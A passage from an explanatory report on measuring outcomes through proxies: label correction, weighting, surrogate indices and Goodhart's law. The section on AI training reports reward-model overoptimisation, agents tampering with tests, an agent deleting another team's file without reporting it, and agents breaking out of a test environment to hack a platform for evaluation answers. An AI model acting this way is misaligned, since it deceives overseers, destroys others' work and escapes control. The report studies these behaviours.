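| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
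| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The combined method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. Intervals from the model's labels alone contained it 67% of the time for emotion and almost never for the other two tasks. The gain over expert labels alone was modest, and nearly zero for toxicity, where the model performed poorly. The model is old, and a more accurate one would save more expert labels.

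The method corrects averages and regressions, not individual labels, so a company couldn't use it to decide which posts to remove. In a regression, it works only when the automatic labels are the outcome, not an explanatory variable.

### Testing theories with learned proxies

*Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies* (Knox, Lucas and Cho, 2022) identifies 48 papers in three leading political science journals from 2018 to 2020 that used machine learning or similar methods. More than two thirds of them estimated a proxy in order to test a causal theory. The paper warns that researchers who treat such a proxy as what it stands for usually get biased estimates and are too confident in them.

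The severity of the bias depends on what else affects the proxy. One common measure of a news outlet's political slant compares the outlet's language with speeches in Congress. Rural outlets and rural legislators both talk about farm subsidies, so the measure may incorrectly score rural news as partisan. Researchers can deal with this by comparing outlets in similarly rural places.

They can't do the same if the cause they are studying changes the proxy directly. Suppose the company shows users a reminder to be polite, and some switch from swearing to politely worded insults. A classifier that relies on swear words would detect less harassment even if the recipients got just as much as before. No adjustment to the classifier's output can distinguish this from a real improvement.

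When the treatment doesn't affect the proxy directly, researchers may still be able to trust the direction of an effect, though not its size. This requires that the treatment shift the whole range of outcomes in the same direction and that the proxy rise with the outcome on average.

Knox and colleagues also found that nearly all of the papers that tested a theory this way ignored the uncertainty from training the proxy. They show why this is a mistake with the extreme case of a researcher who trains a classifier on one positive and one negative example, applies it to unlimited data and reports a result with no margin of error.

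A correction based on a paired sample avoids that absurd result, because such a classifier would make many mistakes on the labelled cases and the margin of error would be wide. The correction can also account for the polite insults if reviewers label random posts from users who saw the reminder and users who didn't, and recognise harassment in both groups. Knox and colleagues recommend at least comparing the corrected estimate with one from the labelled cases alone. A large gap suggests that the classifier makes systematic errors or that the labelled cases are unusual.

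### When the paired sample isn't random

Companies often have labels already, but from a review queue full of suspicious cases. Suppose that users report 10% of posts, but 900 of the company's 1,000 labelled posts are reported ones. Reviewers flag 50% of the reported posts and 2% of the others. The raw share is $(450+2)/1000=45.2\%$, but the share among all posts is

$$0.10\times50\%+0.90\times2\%=6.8\%.$$

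To get this figure from the labelled posts, the company weights each post by its type's share of all posts divided by that type's share of the sample. Reported posts get a weight of $0.10/0.90=0.11$ and the others get $0.90/0.10=9$. Prediction-powered inference can use the same weights, applied to the differences between the reviewers' labels and the classifier's.

Large weights make an estimate unstable. In this example, two flagged posts out of 100 represent all the harassment that nobody reported, and a third would raise the estimate from 6.8% to 7.7%. The *effective sample size* measures the loss:

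$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{8111}\approx123.$$

The 1,000 labels are therefore worth roughly 123 from a random sample.

Weighting also assumes that, within each type, the labelled posts resemble the unlabelled ones. If the queue contains only the nastiest unreported posts, 2% is too high and no weight based on reporting can fix it. If some type of post never enters the queue, there are no labelled posts of that type to weight. A company knows the right weights if it sets the selection rates itself, but if it has to work out the weights afterwards, it relies on having recorded everything that affected selection.

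### Meta's four levels

The right correction depends on what is wrong with the proxy. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), a team at Meta, describe *proxymate*, a software package that checks a proxy at four levels and matches each failure to a remedy.

| Level | What it checks | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Whether the paired sample resembles the population | Some kinds of case are too common in the sample | Weighting |
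| Unit | Whether the proxy matches the primary measure case by case | Scores are too high or low by a constant | Subtract the average error |
| Unit | | Predicted probabilities don't match observed rates | Recalibrate the scores |
| Unit | | The proxy ranks cases badly | Replace the proxy |
| Estimate | Whether both give the same total or effect | The total is wrong or its interval too narrow | Prediction-powered inference |
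| Domain | Whether the relationship holds in other periods, places or experiments | The error follows a stable pattern | Fit a line to past results and adjust |
| Domain | | The error varies unpredictably | Widen the interval |

Recalibration can't repair a bad ranking because it changes the scores without reordering them. If a harmless post scores 0.8 and a threat scores 0.6, any rising curve that converts scores into probabilities still gives the harmless post the higher probability.

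A proxy can work at one level but fail at another. For example, noisy errors on single cases may cancel out in a total, as they did for a model that Meta uses to predict nonpayment. Checks at the domain level need results from several past settings, and Darmon and colleagues consider these checks unreliable with fewer than five settings.

The levels run in order because the later ones use weights from the representativity check. Meta's attempt to measure scams on a messaging platform shows why the order matters.

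### The scam case

Meta wanted to know what share of more than a million accounts were involved in scams. The primary measure was expert review, which was available for about 42,000 accounts from a review queue where suspicious accounts were overrepresented. Meta considered three proxies: a larger-scale human review (A) and two classifiers based on language models (B and C). Darmon and colleagues altered the figures for confidentiality but say they preserved the relative sizes and the conclusions.

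Experts found scams in 31.9% of the accounts from the queue. After weighting, the estimate for the whole population was 3.0%.

Proxy A agreed well with the experts on items in the queue. After weighting, the proxies' sensitivity to scams fell to 17.3% for A, 31.6% for B and 30.1% for C, because they were good at detecting the kinds of scam that had already attracted attention and poor at detecting the rest.

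Proxy A's estimate for the population was 13.9%. Prediction-powered inference without the weights lowered it only to 10.7%, about three and a half times the weighted expert figure of 3.0%. The correction was too small because it was based on A's error in the queue, where A was too high by about 3 points. If 3.0% is correct, A was too high by about 11 points in the population. A team that skipped the representativity check would have published 10.7% with a confidence interval that looked reasonable.

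The 3.0% is doubtful too. The sample passed a check on its average characteristics but failed one on effective sample size, which means a few heavily weighted accounts had a lot of influence on the result. Darmon and colleagues call the 3.0% the best available estimate, not the truth. They rejected all three proxies, and Meta began developing a combination of several signals instead.

When weights are this unstable, Darmon and colleagues suggest labelling more cases of the kinds the sample lacks. A team that can't do this can limit its claim to the kinds of case the sample covers well, or report a range based on different assumptions about the rest. For the scam estimate, a few thousand randomly chosen accounts might have been more useful than all 42,000 from the queue, although random samples contain few scams when scams are rare.

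### When a correction adds error

Darmon and colleagues also prove that correcting a proxy can make an estimate worse. Let $\phi$ be the proxy's true bias and $\sigma_\Delta$ the standard deviation of the differences between primary measure and proxy. Apart from sampling error in the unlabelled data, which affects both estimates, the expected squared error is $\phi^2$ without the correction and $\sigma_\Delta^2/n$ with it. The correction therefore helps only if

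$$|\phi|>\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For the harassment classifier, $\sigma_\Delta$ is 0.26, so the threshold is 0.8 points with 1,000 labels and 2.6 points with 100. The classifier's bias of about 5 points is well above both. But correcting an unbiased proxy only adds the random error of the paired sample. Something similar happened in the emotion task, where the model's labels were off by only 2 points on average and the uncorrected estimates had a smaller typical error than the corrected ones (2.9 points against 3.2).

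This argument for skipping the correction is weaker than it may seem, because nobody knows $\phi$ and the paired sample estimates it with a standard error of exactly $\sigma_\Delta/\sqrt{n}$. The labels therefore can't reliably show which side of the threshold a small bias is on. The uncorrected interval also doesn't account for bias. With a million posts its margin is about 0.06 points, so a bias of half a point would put the true value far outside the interval, even though the estimate would be quite close. Skipping the correction makes sense for someone who needs one good guess and has earlier evidence that the bias is small, but someone who has to report a valid margin of error should usually keep the correction.

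### The gap that remains

All these methods correct a proxy toward the primary measure, so they carry over any errors in that measure. Chew and Williams (2026) demonstrate this in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. They simulated two human labellers who tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and used the labellers' majority verdict as the standard for the correction. In three scenarios with 1,000 runs each, the 95% intervals for a regression slope never contained the true value.

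The solution is to have experts recheck a random sample of the human labels, use the difference to correct those labels, and then use the corrected labels to correct the classifier's estimate. If experts rechecked some of the 1,000 posts and found that the reviewers' rate was 1 point too high, the company's estimate would fall from 7% to 6%. In the simulations, this method restored the intervals to about 95% coverage. It was also more precise than using the experts' labels alone when the ordinary labels contained useful information.

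Sometimes no trustworthy measure is available for correcting an estimate. In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) study official records of disaster losses, which depend on how well each county collects its data. Without the true losses for even a sample of counties, they estimate the reporting error from other measurements, such as sensor readings. They have to assume that whatever distorts the records doesn't affect those measurements.

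A second round of checking can only bring the estimate closer to what the experts would decide. Chew and Williams acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that the experts' procedure captures what researchers meant to measure. If neither the reviewers nor the experts recognise a threat written in slang, it counts as harmless in every version of the company's estimate. Labelling another 100,000 posts would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still leave out such threats.

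## What happens when a system is changed to raise a proxy

A paired sample can show how a proxy relates to its target in the current system, but that relationship may not hold once someone changes the system to raise the proxy. People who click may be happier than people who don't, but a page redesigned to get more clicks won't necessarily make anyone happier.

### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a company tries two designs of a results page and asks every visitor whether they were satisfied:

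| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who click | 40% | 60% |
| Satisfied, among those who click | 60% | 40% |
| Satisfied, among those who don't | 20% | 15% |
| Satisfied overall | 36% | 30% |

The last row is a weighted average of the two rows above it:

$$0.40\times0.60+0.60\times0.20=36\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.60\times0.40+0.40\times0.15=30\%.$$

In both designs, people who click are happier than people who don't, yet B, which gets more clicks, satisfies fewer people. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, after the medical term for a proxy for a patient's outcome.

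Someone who had satisfaction data only from design A would have expected B to satisfy $0.60\times0.60+0.40\times0.20=44\%$ of visitors. That forecast assumes the new design changes only how many people click. But B also made both groups less satisfied, perhaps because it replaced clear titles with teasing ones. The extra clicks alone would have raised overall satisfaction by 8 points, but the lower satisfaction within each group reduced it by 14.

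*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. In this example, they amount to the following:

1. Within each design, people who click are at least as likely to be satisfied as people who don't.
2. The new design doesn't reduce clicks.
3. People who click are at least as satisfied with the new design as with the old one, and so are people who don't click.

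The example meets the first two conditions but not the third. The company can check the third only by measuring satisfaction under both designs, so no amount of click data would have revealed the problem.

The paradox can occur even if a design affects satisfaction only through clicks. Suppose that 80 out of 100 visitors would be satisfied only if they clicked, and the other 20 only if they didn't. Clicking raises satisfaction on average, but if a new design persuades only those 20 to click, clicks rise and satisfaction falls. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) attributes the paradox to unmeasured factors that influence both the proxy and the outcome, such as the type of visitor in this example.

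In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress frequent extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors, because survivors who had them were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

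### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for a surrogate. Among people with the same surrogate value, the distribution of outcomes must be the same whichever treatment they received. If $W$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome, then $W$ and $Y$ must be independent given $S$. Clicks fail this test in the example above because, among people who clicked, 60% were satisfied with design A and only 40% with design B.

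A single proxy rarely passes, because most treatments work in several ways. Smaller classes, for example, may raise pupils' later earnings partly through social skills that a maths test doesn't measure. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several short-term outcomes. Their method uses an experiment that recorded the short-term outcomes and a separate set of records that also includes the long-term outcome:

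1. In the separate records, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones.
2. Use the model to predict the long-term outcome of each person in the experiment. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for people who didn't.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is $4\times0.5+2\times1=4$ percentage points.

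The method needs three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: nothing unrecorded influenced both who received the treatment and how they did. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: the short-term outcomes together meet Prentice's criterion.
- *Comparability*: people with the same short-term outcomes and background have the same long-term prospects in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions can't be tested with these data. The experiment doesn't measure the long-term outcome, and the separate records don't show who received the treatment.

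Online advertising illustrates the risk. In data from informative adverts, people who click often go on to buy. A clickbait advert also attracts clicks, but from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks would predict sales that never happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error, because uninterested people soon leave.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, using a model fitted to three other sites. The estimated effect on employment over nine years was close to the one measured directly, and its standard error was 35% smaller. This is encouraging, but all four sites belonged to the same programme in the same state, the setting in which sites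 are most likely to be comparable. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have worked for many similar programmes.

The small standard error can also mislead. At a workshop described in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities warned that the margin of error around an index leaves out any bias from failed assumptions. They expected such bias on their own platforms, because people with more free time use an app more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such shared causes makes an index overstate long-term effects. In a 21-month experiment with adverts on the music service Pandora, estimates from non-experimental data sometimes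 had the wrong sign.

### Comparing effects across past experiments

A company that has run many experiments can test a proxy more directly. For each experiment, it calculates the effects on the proxy and the target, then checks how well the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the target.

Darmon and colleagues describe such a test at Meta. A financial risk team wanted to know how changes to its systems affected nonpayment, but had to wait more than 60 days to find out who hadn't paid, so it built a model to predict the outcome immediately. Darmon and colleagues then compared predicted and actual effects in 22 past experiments, which had tested 27 changes, or "arms". As in the scam case, Meta altered the figures for confidentiality.

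| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the variation in actual effects that predicted effects explain ($R^2$) | 0.82 |
| Change in the actual effect for each unit of predicted effect (slope) | 0.98 |
| Arms in which both effects had the same direction | 23 of 27 |
| Average error when predicting an arm left out of the analysis | 0.84 |
| Typical standard error of an actual effect | 0.41 |

The model predicted individual payments poorly, but its errors largely cancelled out in the averages. The team now uses it in about 300 experiments a year to decide whether a change helps or harms. When the exact size of an effect matters, the team still waits for the real outcome, because the average prediction error was about twice the typical standard error. If the model predicts an effect of 1.0, the measured effect could easily be 0.2 or 1.8.

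Darmon and colleagues attribute these errors to noise in the 60-day outcome, since they found no sign that the relationship varied between arms. This is plausible because a few very noisy arms could raise the average error without changing the typical standard error. But if the outcome is that noisy, these experiments also can't show that the model predicts effect sizes accurately.

The evidence on direction is better but not conclusive. With only 27 arms, a success rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 94%. Both effects in each arm also came from the same people, so if one group happened to contain more reliable payers, its predicted and actual payments would both look better even if the change did nothing.

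Sigerson and colleagues describe two ways to deal with such shared noise. A company can randomly reshuffle people between the groups, which removes any real effect, and measure how strongly the proxy and target still appear related. It can also split each experiment in two, then estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and on the target from the other.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested proxies on a larger scale, using 1,098 arms from 200 Netflix experiments. About 95% of the time, an index based on the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as the results after 63 days. But it identified only 65% of the arms that had a significant benefit after 63 days. According to *PROXIMA* (2026), 79% of the launches recommended based on the index were correct.

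These figures are compatible if most changes have no clear effect. Suppose 10 out of 100 changes deserve a launch. The index finds 6.5 of them and wrongly recommends about 1.7 others, so it makes about 5 mistakes in 100 decisions, while a company that never launched anything would make only 10.

### How often short-term gains become losses

The participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. Researchers at Microsoft, for instance, couldn't find a single experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. The known exceptions often involve the quality of content:

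| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped using some quality signals, such as a clickbait measure, for some users | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time on the platform | More time after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
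| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

A team that judged these changes by early activity would have made the wrong decision each time. The experts also mentioned games that charge players aggressively, which raises revenue until the players leave.

Reversals may be more common than the record suggests. Companies usually stop experiments that look harmful at first, so they have little evidence about how often early losses would have become gains. Sigerson and colleagues also studied business outcomes, such as how many people use a platform each day after six months, but these are still proxies for whether the platform is good for its users.

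### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in the economy tend to collapse once officials use them to control it. People now call this *Goodhart's law* and apply it to any measure that becomes less informative when someone tries to raise it. This can happen in several ways.

The simplest reason a high proxy score tends to overstate the target is chance. Suppose a case's proxy score is its target value plus an error, and the target value and error are independent and have the same distribution, with a mean of 0. If a case scores 3, the target value and the error have the same expected value by symmetry. They add up to 3, so each has an expected value of 1.5.

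If the variances differ and both distributions are normal, the expected target is

$$E[T\mid P=p]=\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(E)}\,p,$$

where $T$ is the target, $E$ the error and $P$ the proxy. With three times as much variance in the error as in the target, a score of 3 implies an expected target of only 0.75.

This form of Goodhart's law makes results disappointing but not harmful. Suppose the target and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, and a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 versions of a system. On average, the chosen version has a score of about 3.5 and a target value of about 1.8. That target value is much better than the average of 0 for a random version, though not as good as the 2.5 from choosing by the target itself.

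Manheim and Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish this from three other problems, which can do real damage.

A proxy may work for ordinary cases but fail for extreme ones. Suppose a score equals the target exactly, except that one version in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 points. If target values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring version has these expected values:

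| Versions to choose from | Expected target value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |

With 1,000 versions to choose from, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the bug, and such a version will almost certainly be chosen. Trying more versions can therefore produce a worse system. König and colleagues warn that a developer who chooses models using estimates of benchmark scores that take little compute could overlook the best one, because these estimates fail for the strongest models.

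A change can also raise the proxy without affecting what connected it to the target. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the company sends everyone a notification on the seventh day, more people will open the app that day, but the notification gives them no new reason to stay.

Finally, people may game a measure once they know it affects them. For example, a school judged by test scores can drill its pupils on the test.

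### YouTube's change from views to watch time

YouTube's search and suggestions used to favour videos that got many views. YouTube wrote that it changed this in 2012 because the old approach had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, such as those with cleavage in their thumbnails, rather than ones that kept people watching. According to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*, the company switched its suggestions to watch time in August and its search later.

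Ranking by views can cause this problem even if nobody changes their behaviour, because it promotes whichever existing videos attract the most clicks. It also gives uploaders a reason to choose misleading titles and images. YouTube's explanation has no figures to separate the two effects, but its joke about thumbnails suggests that uploaders had adapted.

YouTube also said in *Expanding custom thumbnails to more partners* (2012) that it had spent months testing how custom thumbnails, which uploaders control, affected watch time before it offered them to more people.

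Fortune (2019) reported that critics blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish videos, and that YouTube was working on new measures. Watch time may still have been a better measure than views, since uploaders had to hold people's attention after the click. But people can spend a long time on things they don't value. Similarly, Twitter's engagement-based ranking favoured political tweets that users said they didn't want.

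### Training AI models to score well

In AI training, the system itself adapts to the proxy. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model may learn to produce answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes, including the kinds of bias found in model graders.

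Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured when raising a proxy starts to do harm. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models to score highly on the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the scores from the large model rose and then fell, while the scores from the smaller models kept rising.

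They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. When they generated $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly it disappears. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Past that point, a wider choice makes the chosen answer worse.

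Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. The language models are now obsolete, and the "true" scores came from another model rather than from people, so the exact curves may not apply today. But the experiment showed that raising the same proxy can help at first and do harm later.

Current AI agents can also cheat on tasks, for instance by interfering with a test instead of solving the problem it is meant to check. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash in this table come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

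| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. Free space went up, but the agent had not done what its users wanted.

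The wide range shows that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in capable models, but not which differences in training matter. Because Gray Swan chose the scenarios, the results also don't show how often the models cheat in everyday work. Automated checks can miss cheating too, so AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, which uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, treats the rates it finds as lower bounds.

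Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Some of them may have thought passing the tests was the whole task. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

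Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new task that came with no record of other agents' work; 70% did, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

The consequences can go beyond a bad test result. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. It also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

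### When optimising a proxy still helps

Much of the evidence suggests that optimising an imperfect measure often improves the target, at least up to a point. When the only problem is random error, picking the option with the highest score is still better than picking at random. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, moderate optimisation improved the answers. On online platforms, the early and late effects of a change usually have the same direction.

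This reply is strongest for small changes of a familiar kind. The platforms' experience comes mostly from such changes, and Sigerson and colleagues report that an index based on experiments with notifications could be very misleading for experiments with ranking. The reply is weaker when a change raises the proxy by lowering quality, when the people or models being scored can adapt, or when a search covers so many options that the top-scoring one is likely to owe its score to a rare error in the proxy. In these cases, a proxy's past success is weak evidence that the next increase in its score will be a real improvement.

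### Ways to limit the damage

The most direct protection is a *held-out measure*, which nobody uses to train or select the system. Facebook discovered the downside of removing its quality signals only because it kept comparing the two groups of users for two years. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. A held-out measure loses its protective value if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions, because the winner's score will again be partly due to luck. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few help check a proxy.

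Using several proxies reduces the influence of any one error on the result. In the earlier example, where the target and the error had equal variance, a case that scores 3 has an expected target value of 1.5 with one proxy and 2.4 with the average of four proxies whose errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected value with four proxies is only about 1.8, and adding more such proxies cannot raise it above 2.

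There is some evidence that combining measures works in practice. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of deciding which customers a company should target. A policy designed to raise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy, but after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the actual effect on revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) found that a new combination of measures would have led to better decisions than Netflix's old proxy across 123 past experiments, and Netflix then adopted it.

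But more measures aren't always better. Sigerson and colleagues found that it is often hard to build a complicated index that beats a short-term version of the target, such as visits this week as a proxy for visits in six months. Their participants also preferred simple measures because managers need to know why a number changed. But simplifying has risks too. Higgins and colleagues warn that psychology researchers tend to keep the evidence that is easiest to interpret and drop the rest, so the remaining measure represents its target less well. A company can partly avoid this conflict by making decisions with a simple measure and using others to check for harm.

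Developers can also limit how far they optimise. In the example with the bug, choosing from 100 versions instead of 1,000 gave a better result. The right limit depends on the proxy, but developers can't find it from the proxy's score, because that score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried penalising a language model for moving too far from the original model, but in their experiments this worked no better than stopping training early. A limit is therefore most useful together with a held-out measure that shows when to stop.

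Remeasuring regularly matters because the relationship between a proxy and its target can change. Sigerson and colleagues note that an index based on old experiments can become outdated as companies try new kinds of change. The new measurements have to come from the changed system, since surveying more visitors to design A alone would not reveal the fall in satisfaction from 36% to 30%. Surveying about 960 visitors to each of the two page designs would give the company an 80% chance of detecting it.
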